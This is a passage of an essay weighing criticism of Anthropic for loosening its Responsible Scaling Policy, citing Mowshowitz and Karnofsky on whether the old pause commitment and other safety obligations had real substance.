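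A reader of Mowshowitz's essay felt badly misled by Anthropic, but was distressed that people were punishing it more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously in the first place. Critics can avoid this by comparing companies on what they do, so that a company that made no promises doesn't escape attention.

Critics reply that they did not create the lack of protection, because if Anthropic was never going to pause, the public had none in 2023 either and only believed that it did. Mowshowitz adds that anger over broken promises was the only enforcement the old commitments had. Karnofsky treated people's tendency to see the RSP as a set of hard commitments as a reason to have fewer of them, and Mowshowitz objected. If critics had kept quiet so that companies would still be rewarded for adopting frameworks, companies could have been rewarded for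 promises they did not intend to keep.

This reply is convincing about the pause commitment, which even sympathetic observers at GovAI had not expected Anthropic to honor. It is less convincing about the rest of the policy. Karnofsky wrote that the old RSP imposed daily burdens on the company, and he thought Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without something like it. A policy with those effects had substance, even if the pause commitment, which many people had found the most reassuring part, was probably empty.
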